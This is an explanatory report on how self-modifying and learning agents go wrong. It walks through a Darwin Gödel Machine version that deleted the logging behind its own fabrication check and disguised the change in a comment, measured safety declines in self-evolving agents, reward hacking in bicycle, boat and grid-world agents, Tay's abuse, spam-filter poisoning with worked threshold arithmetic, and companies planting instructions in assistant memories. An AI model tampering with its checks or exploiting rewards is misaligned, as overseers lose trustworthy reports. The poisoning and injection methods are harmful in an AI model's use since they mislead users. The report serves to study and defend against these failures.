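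Version 114 achieved a perfect average score of 2.0 after only two modifications. It had removed the code that logged the markers, which stopped the check from detecting fabrications without fixing the underlying problem. A comment in the new code described the change as using a "structured format instead of text markers", which would look like ordinary tidying to a hurried reader. The runner-up, version 96, scored 1.67 without evading the check. Its ancestors had improved the logging and then tried various fixes, such as deleting claims of tool use when no tool had run.

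The hidden checking functions were still intact when version 114 got its score, but they relied on a log that the agent's own code produced. H59 had similarly altered the records behind its score. To prevent this, a protected layer must also cover the evidence that the scoring code uses. In this experiment, a recorder outside the agent's code could have logged the tool calls. Hiding the checks seemed to help, since Zhang and colleagues found that this kind of hacking was more frequent when the agent could see the checks, but they gave no counts.

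The archive made the trick easy to trace because it recorded each version's parent and code changes. Anyone who doubted the perfect score could follow two modifications and find the deleted lines. The archive also kept the earlier versions, so they could be restored. But it does not flag cheating, so someone has to be suspicious enough to read it. High-scoring versions are also more likely to become parents, so a version whose cheating went undetected would tend to have many descendants. Sakana AI acknowledges that catching the trick was easy in this case and that preventing such attempts needs more work.

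### Safety before and after adaptation

Self-modification can also make an agent less safe without producing a suspicious score. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) looked for this in *Your Agent May Misevolve* by giving agents safety tests before and after they adapted. The agents learned mostly from ordinary tasks, without the hostile users who have corrupted other systems.

The coding agent SE-Agent worked through a set of programming problems three times and saved the strategies it drew from them. Its underlying model did not change. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before this process, but only 54.4% with the saved strategies in its memory. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, and the rest were neither refused nor successful.

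Another experiment used AFlow, a program that searches for better workflows, the sequences of steps in which an agent calls its model. After 20 rounds of optimisation on programming exercises, its final workflow generated three answers, then had the model combine them or choose the best. When the request was for malicious code, the model favoured detailed, working answers over harmless stubs in that last step.

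Shao and colleagues tried adding a short instruction to each agent. SE-Agent's instruction was to treat its memories as references and decide independently. The instruction added to the final step of the AFlow workflow was to pay attention to safety. Neither instruction recovered even half of the loss.

| Adaptation and measure | Before | After | With the repair | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
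| Memory: harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% | 28% |
| Memory: harmful requests that succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% | 38% |
| Workflow: harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% | 24% |
| Workflow: harmful requests that succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% | 20% |

An agent could also learn from its memories to please customers at the company's expense. In a simulated service job, an agent behaved stably for about 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and began to associate refunds with good ratings. By round 60 its safety had fallen sharply. Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 cases in which past successes pointed towards the wrong action. None of the models they tested acted unsafely without the memories, but with them the average unsafe rate was 71.8%. The instruction to treat memories as references reduced it to 51.4%. The cases were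 designed to mislead, so these rates do not predict how often models would act unsafely in ordinary use.

The experiments on tools found other weaknesses. An agent might write and save a tool for unpacking archives in one task, then use it in another on an archive built to overwrite files elsewhere on the computer. Across eight models and 25 such pairs of tasks, agents acted unsafely 65.5% of the time on average. Without a before-and-after comparison, this figure doesn't show how much of the danger came from saving and reusing tools. Shao and colleagues proposed scanning new tools for vulnerabilities and checking them again before reuse, but did not test this.

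The researchers tested a repair for tools taken from the internet. They hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects and asked agents to turn the projects into tools. The most cautious model refused only 7.28% of the time. When told to assess each project's safety first, it refused 69.0% of the time. This was the largest improvement from any of the repairs, but the model still accepted almost a third of the malicious projects.

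Some agents also retrain the underlying model. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) reports that the rate of unsafe completions by SEAgent, an agent that operates a computer, rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. Shao and colleagues gave another self-trained model a round of safety training, which raised its share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the original level.

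### Measurements from 2026

Later studies found the same pattern with better controls. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents save experience from harmless tasks only and then gave them harmful ones. All seven models became less safe. On a test of harmful browser tasks, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's success rate rose from 17% to 23% and GPT-4o's rose from 37% to 50%.

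A longer prompt can change a model's behaviour whatever it contains, so Zhao and colleagues also replaced the saved experience with extra instructions of the same length. The rates were then 17% and 38%, close to their starting values, so the content of the experience had caused the change. That content was mostly about how to complete tasks, with little about when to refuse them. Saving examples of refusals limited the damage, but the agents then failed a larger number of harmless tasks, apparently because they refused too readily.

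*Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) measured refusals during self-evolution in three model families, using two algorithms. The models refused 96–99% of harmful requests at the start and around 70–75% after 500 steps, with most of the decline in the first 200 steps.

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared personal assistants that could update their instructions, memory or tools with otherwise identical ones that could not. It tested three models with each of the three kinds of update. The updating assistants completed more tasks in eight of the nine combinations, but in all nine they had safety failures on tasks that the other assistants handled safely. In one example, feedback on an earlier task led an assistant to change its own instructions, and it later disclosed access information unnecessarily.

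This comparison overstates the usual difference, because Das and colleagues searched for tasks where the updating assistant would fail and its twin would not. It is still good evidence that the updates can cause failures. Das and colleagues also found that the assistants' written reasoning often reflected the change, and that monitoring that reasoning could prevent some unsafe actions with few false alarms.

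### What a protected layer leaves open

Lenat's remedy, a protected layer, stops an agent from rewriting its own score. It would not have prevented the decline in safety in Shao and colleagues' experiments, because the agents there scored well without tampering with their scores. AFlow kept workflows that solved more programming exercises. Its scores were accurate, but they did not measure whether the agent refused harmful requests, so a workflow could refuse fewer of them without scoring lower. The refund agent's high rating was also accurate.

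Eurisko's fleets are a harmless example of the same problem. In Traveller, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 became 100. Eurisko therefore designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so that after the first hit they still had enough crew to fight as before. Lenat didn't mind such loopholes because he wanted to win a tournament. But a navy that wanted real warships would have gotten a useless design, even though the simulator worked exactly as written.

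The organisers changed the rules for 1982 to try to close the loopholes Eurisko had used. Among other changes, they banned the repairs during battle that had made one of its ships especially useful. Eurisko found new loopholes and won again. According to Johnson, the organisers then said they would end the tournaments if Lenat entered and won a third time, and he withdrew.

The most direct way to improve a self-modifying agent is to measure its safety as well as its performance. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding safety to the criteria the system uses to judge new versions, and perhaps adding a component the system cannot modify, which could evaluate the rest and halt it. Developers could, for instance, test every new version on the same harmful requests and reject any version that refused fewer than its parent. This would have caught the declines that Shao and colleagues measured in SE-Agent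 and AFlow.

But a safety test can become a target too, as the missing markers show. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping some tests out of selection entirely, as Zhang and colleagues did when they tested their SWE-bench agent on Polyglot. If developers repeatedly use a hidden test to reject versions, the remaining versions may gradually fit that test too, even though the agent never sees it.

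Some safety methods rely on a teacher that stays fixed while the agent changes. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* points out that these methods do not help with agents that supply their own feedback. It treats whether an agent can stay safe while repeatedly modifying itself without human input as an open question. Eurisko and the Darwin Gödel Machine cannot answer that question because people read the changes in both cases.

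## The simulated bicycle and the racing boat that were rewarded for going in circles

Eurisko's H59 and version 114 of the Darwin Gödel Machine earned undeserved scores by altering the records those scores were based on. An agent can also earn high reward for useless behaviour without tampering with anything, if its designers reward the wrong thing. In 1998 two researchers at the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen reported that their agent, which was learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal, rode in circles instead. In 2016 a boat in a racing game also went in circles. A theorem from 1999 shows how to prevent the bicycle's failure, but it would not have prevented the boat's.

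### Learning to ride

*Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"; Randløv, 1998) describes an earlier stage of the simulator, when the agent only had to stay upright. At each time step, the agent received the bicycle's tilt, the speed and acceleration of the tilt, and the handlebars' angle and turning speed. It then chose how hard to turn the handlebars and whether to lean. The only feedback was a penalty when the bicycle fell over, after which the simulator put it back at the same starting point. In one run, none of the first 151 rides was longer than 7 metres. On average, an agent fell about 500 times before it could balance for 1,000 seconds.

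Learning was slow partly because a penalty for falling gives little information about which movement caused the fall. Before falling, the agent may have turned the handlebars left, right and left again, and some of those turns may have helped. The next task, riding to a goal a kilometre away, made this problem much worse. If the only reward comes at the goal, an agent that falls within a few metres never receives a reward to learn from.

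Designers therefore add shaping rewards, which are extra rewards for progress towards the goal. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* trace the idea to the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who in 1938 proposed teaching animals complex behaviour by guiding them through simpler steps. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), the agent received a shaping reward for riding towards the goal. At first there was no penalty for riding away from it, and the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Randløv and Alstrøm explained that this behaviour "was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function" (quoted in Klassen's 2016 lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*). The agent earned reward while approaching the goal on one half of each circle and lost nothing while moving away on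 the other.

The natural fix is to penalize the agent for moving away from the goal as much as it is rewarded for moving closer. Randløv and Alstrøm later solved the combined problem of balancing and riding to a goal, but Cook notes in *It Takes Two Neurons To Ride a Bicycle* that their agent needed 1,700 practice rides and still could not ride in a straight line.

### A bonus that circling cannot collect

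Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out which shaping rewards are safe in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). They showed that a designer can add the following bonus to any reward without changing which policy is best:

F(s, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

Here s is the state before a step and s' is the state after it. The potential, Φ, is a number the designer assigns to each state, usually higher for states that look closer to success. The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the agent values a reward one step later compared with the same reward now. If γ is 1, the bonus is the change in potential.

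For the bicycle, the potential could be minus the distance to the goal in metres. The agent then gains a point for every metre it gets closer and loses a point for every metre it moves away. Suppose it rides a loop of ten steps, five that each bring it a metre closer and five that each take it a metre away.

| Shaping reward (γ = 1) | Five approaching steps | Five receding steps | One lap | 201 laps |
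|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 for approaching, 0 for receding | +5 | 0 | +5 | +1,005 |
| Change in distance | +5 | −5 | 0 | 0 |

Riding straight to a goal 1,000 metres away earns a 1,000-point bonus under either scheme. With the one-sided reward, the agent can earn more than that by riding 201 laps, and it can go on circling. Circling earns nothing if the reward is the change in distance to the goal.

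Penalizing the agent for time does not reliably solve the problem. In an example that Klassen uses, the agent loses 1 point for every step and gains 100 for reaching the goal, and a designer adds 3 points for each step in the right direction. A step forward now gains 2 points and a step back loses 1, so going forward and back gains 1 point every time. An agent that repeats this for long enough gets more points than it would by reaching the goal.

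The potential-based bonus avoids this on any route, not just on simple loops. If the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to sₙ, the discounted total of its bonuses is:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)]

The first bracket contributes γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so they cancel. The terms for every other state between the first and the last cancel in the same way, so the sum telescopes to γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). If γ is less than 1 and the potentials are bounded, γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks towards zero as the ride goes on, leaving −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy therefore gets the same total bonus from a given start, so the bonus can't change how the policies rank. For the same reason, a policy that is nearly the best with the bonus is also nearly the best without it.

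The guarantee holds only if the γ in the bonus is the agent's own discount factor, as *Learning to Run with Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Demonstrations from Video Data* (2020) points out. Suppose the agent's discount factor is 0.99 but the designer still uses the plain change in distance. If the agent approaches first and moves away afterwards, its losses come later and count for slightly less, so its first lap earns about 0.24 points instead of 0.

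If γ is 1, the last state's term does not shrink, so the theorem requires that every policy eventually reaches an end state and that this state has a potential of zero. The bicycle's ride can end at the goal or in a fall, so both endings must have a potential of zero. Otherwise, a ride that ended in a fall near the goal would keep a larger bonus than one that ended in a fall at the start, which could change which policy is best. The original theorem also assumes that each state's potential stays fixed, but later work extended it to potentials that change over time.

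Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any other kind of bonus may make a worse policy earn the most reward, unless the designer knows something more about the problem. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a football-playing agent that earns a bonus for touching the ball. It might learn to keep touching the ball and letting go instead of trying to win.

The bonus leaves the best policy unchanged, but it helps the agent learn by giving it a better starting point. Wiewiora (2011) proved that, for several RL algorithms, a learner that receives the bonus makes the same updates as a learner that receives no bonus but starts with the potential added to its estimates of future reward. The potential therefore acts as a first guess about which states are good, and the agent can correct that guess through experience. A bad guess may waste training time, but it doesn't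 change the goal. Ng, Harada and Russell found that good potentials shortened learning substantially. In one of their experiments, an agent crossed a grid in which each move went the intended way only about 80% of the time, and the potential was based on the distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

Many engineers still use shaping rewards that lack this protection. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful uses of RL in robotics have relied on simpler bonuses that can change the best policy, while studies of potential-based bonuses have mostly covered grid worlds and other simple systems. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues applied eight simple checks to published reward functions for self-driving cars and found flaws in nearly all of them. An unprotected bonus can still produce a good robot, but the designer has to monitor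 the robot's behavior.

### The boat that never finished

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an RL agent that OpenAI trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players normally try to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI's researchers assumed a high score would mean a well-run race, so they used the score as the reward.

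The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each pass for just after they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It still scored 20% more on average than human players, and more than anyone could score by completing the course normally. A researcher who looked only at the scores would have concluded that the agent raced better than people.

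In OpenAI's account, the points were the boat's whole reward, so it had no base reward for finishing the race. Krakovna and colleagues describe the points as a shaping reward that changed the best policy because it was not potential-based, which would make the boat another case of the mistake made with the bicycle. But a shaping reward is added to a base reward for the real task, so this description does not fit OpenAI's account.

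For that reason, the 1999 theorem could not have fixed the boat's behaviour, and OpenAI would still have had to reward finishing the race. If OpenAI had added a potential-based bonus for progress along the course, the bonus would have cancelled out over each circle, leaving the points from the three targets. The theorem guarantees that such a bonus doesn't change the best policy, which here was to circle. If OpenAI had replaced the points with a potential-based bonus, every policy would have earned the same total, including those that never finished the race.

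OpenAI suggested three other ways to do this. The agent could imitate human players, who nearly always try to finish. People could judge its attempts, and OpenAI thought a very small amount of this feedback might have stopped the circling. Or the agent could infer from many racing games that the point is usually to finish. OpenAI warned that with this last approach, an agent trained on games with only a small penalty for leaving the road might treat leaving a real road as a minor matter. These were proposals, and the evidence for them comes from other games.

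### Learning the reward from people

OpenAI and DeepMind used human judgement to train agents in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). A person watches two one- or two-second clips of the agent's behaviour and picks the better one. A neural network called a reward model learns to predict these choices, and the agent learns by RL to earn the reward the model predicts. The person keeps comparing new clips while the agent trains.

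The reward model assigns a number to each moment and adds the numbers up over the clip. If the totals for two clips are R₁ and R₂, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first is

e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

Two equal totals give a 50% chance, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Training adjusts the numbers until the predictions fit the choices people made.

With 700 comparisons for each task, the agents nearly matched ordinary RL on a set of simulated robotics tasks. The results on seven Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons each. In Q*bert, the agent never got past the first level. In the driving game Enduro, it did better than the ordinary RL agent because people tended to reward any progress towards passing other cars, which in effect supplied a good shaping reward without anyone writing a formula.

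Another Enduro experiment is more relevant to the boat. The game's score rewards overtaking, but people trained an agent to drive level with the other cars, as OpenAI reported in *Learning from human preferences* (2017). Human comparisons can therefore teach an agent a goal that the score does not express. People also taught a simulated robot to do backflips with about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of one person's time. OpenAI's researchers spent two hours writing a formula for the same trick, and the resulting backflip was less elegant.

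*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) added demonstrations to this method. The agent first imitated a human player, then improved through comparisons. Most of the experiments used simulated judges whose preferences followed the game's score. Demonstrations typically halved the amount of feedback needed. In Montezuma's Revenge, which requires a lot of exploration, agents made no progress from comparisons alone. But in Enduro the demonstrations made the agent worse, because the human expert was not very good at the game. An agent imitating people would probably have steered the boat towards the finishing line, though no faster than they did.

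An agent can also exploit errors in a learned reward. DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback* describes what happened when people stopped giving feedback early in training. The agent later reached situations that nobody had judged, and the reward model sometimes predicted far too much reward for them. In one ball game, the agent learned to hit the ball back and forth endlessly instead of winning or losing the point. As with the bicycle, the agent exploited a faulty reward, but this one was learned rather than written by hand. Continued feedback would let people mark down the endless rallies.

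More feedback does not help if the people giving it cannot see what is wrong. A simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned instead to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The judges rewarded this because they preferred clips that looked like grasping. OpenAI then added thick white lines to the scene so that the judges could estimate depth. This was a sensible repair because it gave the judges better evidence, but the lines help only with errors of depth, and OpenAI gave no counts of false grasps before and after. People could still reward behavior that only looked good, and the problem reappeared on a much larger scale when ChatGPT learned to flatter its users, partly from their ratings.

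### Language models in a small boat race

Recent language models can explain what a race is, which might help them avoid the boat's mistake. Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested this in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, using text versions of small grid worlds that researchers had designed in 2017 for simpler RL agents. In one of these, Boat Race, the agent moves around a circuit and earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. A score hidden from the agent measures whether it is completing laps.

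Çağatan and Zhao first tested four models from 2025 without training them on the task. The prompt showed the grid and listed the possible moves, but did not mention the goal or the reward. They then used RL to train smaller Qwen2.5 models on the visible reward.

| Agent in Boat Race | Hidden score for laps | Visible reward |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | −14.0 | −19.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −9.1 | −19.9 |
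| Qwen3-235B-Instruct, told to complete laps | 22.0 | 6.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.7 | 9.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 48.4 | 24.1 |
| Qwen2.5 (7 and 14 billion parameters), after RL | near 0 | about 22 |

Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps almost perfectly, but GPT-5-mini did not. In one episode, after step 36, it repeatedly stepped onto an arrow tile and back off again until the end, even though it wrote in its reasoning that it had been going back and forth. Çağatan and Zhao call this reward hacking, but the evidence for that is weak. GPT-5-mini was not learning from the reward and had not been told what earned it, and its behaviour earned much less than completing laps would have. It may have been confused about what to do.

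The trained models resemble the bicycle and the boat much more closely. Before training, they did badly on both measures. RL then raised their visible reward to about 22 by training them to move back and forth over a single arrow tile. Their hidden score ended near 0, while completing laps would have brought it to about 50. The visible reward was almost the same for both behaviours, since Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned only 24.1 for nearly perfect laps. The models found the back-and-forth movement almost immediately, and training reinforced it before they had tried a full lap.

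Using larger models did not solve the problem, at least up to 14 billion parameters, although the largest run stopped before training had fully settled. A standard technique that encourages an agent to vary its actions did not help either. A mild version made no difference, and a version ten times stronger made the models produce incoherent text. In another grid world, Çağatan and Zhao tried a prompt that asked the model to explore and to question the obvious move. The model explored more at first, but then found the shortcut and kept using it. None of these changes altered the reward, which caused the problem in Boat Race. An obvious next experiment would be to reward completed laps directly.

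The other grid worlds produced related failures. In one, an agent could take a shortcut through a hazardous area and lost reward for it only when a supervisor was present. All four of the 2025 models preferred the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there. In another, the agent had to reach a goal on an island without walking into the water, and it lost a point for every step. Most of the smaller models learned during RL to walk straight into the water, because this ended the attempt early and lost fewer points than wandering without finding the goal.

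A good hidden score could also be misleading. One test measured whether an agent would avoid a tile that might shut it down, and Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored very well because it did not try to avoid the tile. Its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the tile for an object to collect. When the tile shut it down, the model concluded that it must have picked the object up.

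## Tay, spam filters and assistants that learned from hostile users

An agent that learns from the public can meet people who mislead it on purpose, which did not happen to the agents that rode a bicycle and steered a boat in circles. In data poisoning, an attacker feeds a learning system chosen examples so that it learns what the attacker wants. The most cited case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released in March 2016 and withdrew within a day, but Microsoft never explained how Tay learned. Google's account of attacks on Gmail's spam filter is clearer about the mechanism. More recently, Microsoft has found companies trying to influence AI assistants through the assistants' memories.

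### Tay's first day

Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot that imitated a 19-year-old American woman, on 23 March 2016 on Twitter and the messaging apps Kik and GroupMe. Its developers built it from anonymised, filtered public data and from material by a staff that included improvisational comedians. Tay was also supposed to keep learning after release. According to the official description, quoted by IFLScience, it would get smarter the more people chatted with it.

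Microsoft had some reason for confidence in Tay because its Chinese chatbot Xiaoice had held more than 40 million conversations since late 2014, apparently without a major incident. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* cites sources at Microsoft who said Tay had filters for vulgarity. Tay also gave canned answers on a few sensitive topics, such as the killing of Eric Garner by New York police.

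Within hours Tay was posting messages that denied the Holocaust and called for a race war. Users of the message boards 4chan and 8chan had spread the word that it could be tricked. BuzzFeed News found that many of the worst posts came from a game in which a user told Tay to "repeat after me" and Tay posted the user's words. One user first tried to get Tay to make an anti-Semitic remark in conversation, then started the game after Tay declined to comment. Others gave Tay a picture of Hitler to exploit a feature that circled a face in a photograph and added a message.

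Tay gained over 50,000 Twitter followers and posted more than 96,000 tweets, according to MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016). Microsoft took it offline about 16 hours after launch. Quartz's *Microsoft’s AI millennial chatbot became a racist jerk* reports that Microsoft also deleted many of the offensive tweets and blocked users who provoked them.

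A Microsoft spokesperson, quoted in eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, blamed a coordinated effort to abuse Tay's "commenting skills". Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, apologised the next day in Microsoft's *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016). Lee wrote that some people had exploited a vulnerability, which he did not describe, in a coordinated attack, and that Microsoft had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack". He said Tay would return only when Microsoft was confident it could better anticipate malicious intent.

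Five days later, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online during testing. Tay tweeted about smoking drugs, then got stuck in a loop, posting the same sentence several times a second to more than 200,000 followers. Microsoft took it down again. Nothing suggests that Tay had learned the loop from anyone.

### How much Tay learned

Tay was a case of data poisoning only if abuse from some users changed what it later wrote to others, because a chatbot can repeat a sentence on command without learning anything from it.

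The Verge searched Tay's tweets for its report, which Zeus News reproduces, and found that many of the nastiest, but not all, were copies of what users had told it to repeat. When somebody asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered that it was made up. Such uncopied answers do not prove that Tay had learned from its attackers, because its original material came from public data and the filtering may have missed some of the same ideas. Putting the same questions to Tay as it was before launch and as it was 16 hours later would settle the matter. Only Microsoft could have done this, and it published no such comparison.

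Quartz noted at the time that it was unclear how much Tay had learned from the abuse. Four years later, IT Pro's *Can Microsoft's new approach to AI erase the memory of Tay?* still could not establish whether the repeating game was a built-in feature or something Tay had picked up. The Tay case study in MITRE ATLAS, a widely used catalogue of attacks on AI systems, is more definite. According to the copy at PromptRiskDB, attackers used the game to skew Tay's dataset, and Tay then repeated the offensive language unprompted to innocent users. This is plausible, since Microsoft had advertised that Tay learned from its conversations, but it goes well beyond what Microsoft has confirmed.

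Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, doubted that "learning" was the right word for what Tay did. In MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft’s Offensive Chatbot Using Tips from Marvin Minsky* (2016), he described the process as recording, slicing and reassembling strings of words. But such a program still changes its behaviour in response to its users, however little it understands, and hostile users can exploit this. Tay is certainly a case of users abusing a chatbot, and probably also a case of poisoning.

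### From Tay to Zo

Hammond listed the fixes that people had already suggested. Microsoft could give Tay a list of terms to avoid, stop it from learning from a single user, keep newly learned material out of its public posts, or have a person moderate it. Moderation would have been difficult because Tay averaged about 100 tweets a minute. At ten seconds per tweet, around 17 people would have had to read without a break. Keeping new material out of public posts looks more practical, because the developers could then inspect what Tay had learned before strangers saw it. The repeating game probably worked without any learning. If so, neither this fix nor a limit on learning from each user would have stopped it, and Microsoft would have needed to remove the game or filter its output.

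Hammond thought these fixes missed the main problem, that Tay did not understand what it was saying. He wanted it to recognise and call out users who were manipulating it, and to name its source whenever it publicly used a "fact" that a user had taught it. He guessed that the shame would deter even the nastiest attackers. That seems optimistic, because the attackers were already posting screenshots of their successes.

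In December 2016 Microsoft released Zo, a chatbot built on the technology of Xiaoice and its Japanese counterpart, Rinna (Microsoft, 2016). At first Zo was available only on the messaging app Kik and only by invitation, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. It also avoided more subjects. It would not discuss Donald Trump, Hillary Clinton, Brexit or Black Lives Matter in the conversations described in Bloomberg's *Microsoft's New Chatbot Zo Won't Talk Politics or Racism*. Zo still learned from its users, but Microsoft's announcement, reposted by HardOCP News, said it had "strong checks and balances".

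Microsoft did not explain what the checks were, so outsiders could see only the smaller audience and the refusals. eWeek's *Microsoft Gives Social AI Chatbots Another Try With Zo* (2016) interpreted the launch as more cautious than Tay's, although Fortune (2016) found it unclear why Microsoft had chosen only one app. Despite the refusals, Zo later told a reporter, during a conversation about healthcare, that the Quran was violent. Even if Zo did better than Tay overall, outsiders could not tell whether this was because of the checks or because a private chat on Kik was a less attractive target than a public Twitter account.

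### How false reports move a spam filter

A spam filter is also a learning agent, and its feedback is much easier to follow than Tay's. The filter sorts incoming mail, users correct it by marking messages as spam or not spam, and its developers train the next version partly on those corrections. Nelson and colleagues showed in 2008 that an attacker who controls some of the training data can make such a filter discard legitimate mail, including particular messages that the victim needs to receive.

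Elie Bursztein, who worked on protecting Google's services from abuse, writes in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge amounts of spam as legitimate, hoping that Gmail's filter would learn to let it through. He counted at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

Suppose, for example, that a simplified spam filter gives every message a suspicion score from 0 to 100. Users have marked 1,000 messages as legitimate, with an average score of 20, and 1,000 as spam, with an average score of 80. The filter sets its threshold halfway between the two averages, at 50, and blocks everything above it. A spammer's messages score 60, so the filter blocks them all.

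The spammer then starts reporting messages of this kind as legitimate. After n false reports, the threshold is

½ × [(1,000 × 20 + n × 60) / (1,000 + n) + 80]

With 250 false reports, the average score of "legitimate" mail rises from 20 to 28 and the threshold from 50 to 54. With 1,000 false reports, the average reaches 40 and the threshold 60, so the spam gets through. Spam that already looks fairly ordinary needs fewer false reports, only 400 if it scores 55. The spammer needs more if the filter has more honest data. With 10,000 honest reports of legitimate mail instead of 1,000, the spammer would need 10,000 false ones to get the original messages through.

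Without a limit on reports per account, a single account could supply all 1,000 false reports. Bursztein recommends preventing a small group of users or internet addresses from contributing a large share of the training data. A developer can cap the number of reports that count from each account, or give each further report from the same account less weight. The table shows what happens if the spammer has 50 accounts and files 20 false reports from each. It assumes every honest user has reported only one message, so the limits do not affect them.

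| Limit on each account | False reports that count | Threshold | Accounts needed to reach 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 60 | 1 |
| Five reports | 250 | 54 | 200 |
| Each report counts half as much as the one before | about 100 | 51.8 | 501 |
| One report | 50 | 51.0 | 1,000 |

With the cap, a spammer needs more accounts to move the threshold, although the number of counted reports required stays the same. Bursztein points out that accounts and addresses are sold on underground markets, and that limits of this kind have helped create the demand for them. A cap therefore makes an attack more expensive but does not prevent it.

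Limiting the reports counted from each IP address, as well as from each account, makes the filter even harder to manipulate. If the spammer's 200 accounts share 20 addresses, a limit of five reports per address lets 100 false reports count, compared with 1,000 under a limit of five per account alone. But people in an office or a university may share an address too, so the filter would also lose some honest reports. A cap also doesn't help when the misleading feedback comes from ordinary users giving their honest opinion, as some of it did when ChatGPT learned to flatter people in 2025.

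### Checking a new filter before release

Some false reports will get past any cap, so Bursztein also recommends checking each new version of the filter before it replaces the old one. In a dark launch, developers run both versions on the same incoming mail, but only the old one decides what users see. They can also run the new version on past mail. In the simplified filter, a shift from 50 to 54 would make the two versions disagree about messages that score between those numbers. If a person checked a sample of those messages and found mostly spam, the developers would know not to release the new version.

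This comparison can miss a slow attack. If spammers move the threshold by half a point with each new version, consecutive versions never disagree about much mail, and each seems acceptable next to a predecessor that was already slightly wrong. A fixed test avoids this problem. Bursztein calls it a golden dataset, a curated collection of attacks and normal messages that every new version must classify accurately before release. Users' reports do not alter the collection, so spammers cannot shift the standard along with the filter. Lenat protected part of Eurisko's code for a similar reason, to prevent Eurisko's own rules from changing it.

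The collection has to include difficult cases. Suppose it contains 100 spam messages with scores spread evenly from 51 to 60. The original filter blocks them all, but a filter with a threshold of 54 lets 40 through, and the developers would notice immediately. If all 100 messages scored around 80, both filters would block every one and the test would miss the change. Spam also changes, so developers have to keep adding new examples, which they need to choose themselves rather than take from the reports they are trying to check.

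A staged release limits the damage if a bad version passes these tests. Developers give the new filter a fraction of the traffic and compare its results with the old one's, so most users never encounter the mistake. Bursztein also advises having controls ready to delay or halt processing while engineers work out what went wrong. Gmail combined a reputation system, two kinds of classifier and other techniques, so a spammer who shifted one classifier still had to get past the rest.

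There is good evidence that attackers tried to poison Gmail's filter, since Google could see the reports arriving, but weaker evidence that the defences worked. Bursztein presents the caps, comparisons and reference tests as advice for anyone building such a system. He does not report how much the four attacks changed Gmail's filter, if at all, or which defence stopped them.

Attackers also use false reports to get legitimate content punished. In 2017, a group of 4chan users left thousands of one-star ratings for the CNN app in Google's and Apple's stores to lower its ranking. Bursztein advises never letting feedback trigger a penalty directly, and first checking whether the feedback is authentic and whether other signals support it. He also warns against punishing whoever seems to benefit, because attackers sometimes buy fake likes for an innocent person's content to cover their tracks.

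### Instructions planted in an assistant's memory

Many AI assistants now save facts and instructions from one conversation and use them in later ones. If a user asks for formal replies, the assistant can store that preference and follow it next week. These memories change the assistant's behaviour without changing the underlying model, as in Shao and colleagues' experiments, where agents' own memories made them less safe. An outsider who gets an entry into the memory can influence the assistant for as long as the entry stays there.

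Microsoft (2026) found companies trying to plant promotional content in AI assistants' memory. Its security researchers reviewed links to AI assistants that appeared in email traffic over 60 days and identified 50 distinct prompts of this kind, from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries. The links typically sat behind a button offering to summarise a web page with AI. Clicking it opened the user's assistant with a request already filled in, which asked for the summary but also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. The most aggressive prompts contained whole passages of marketing copy.

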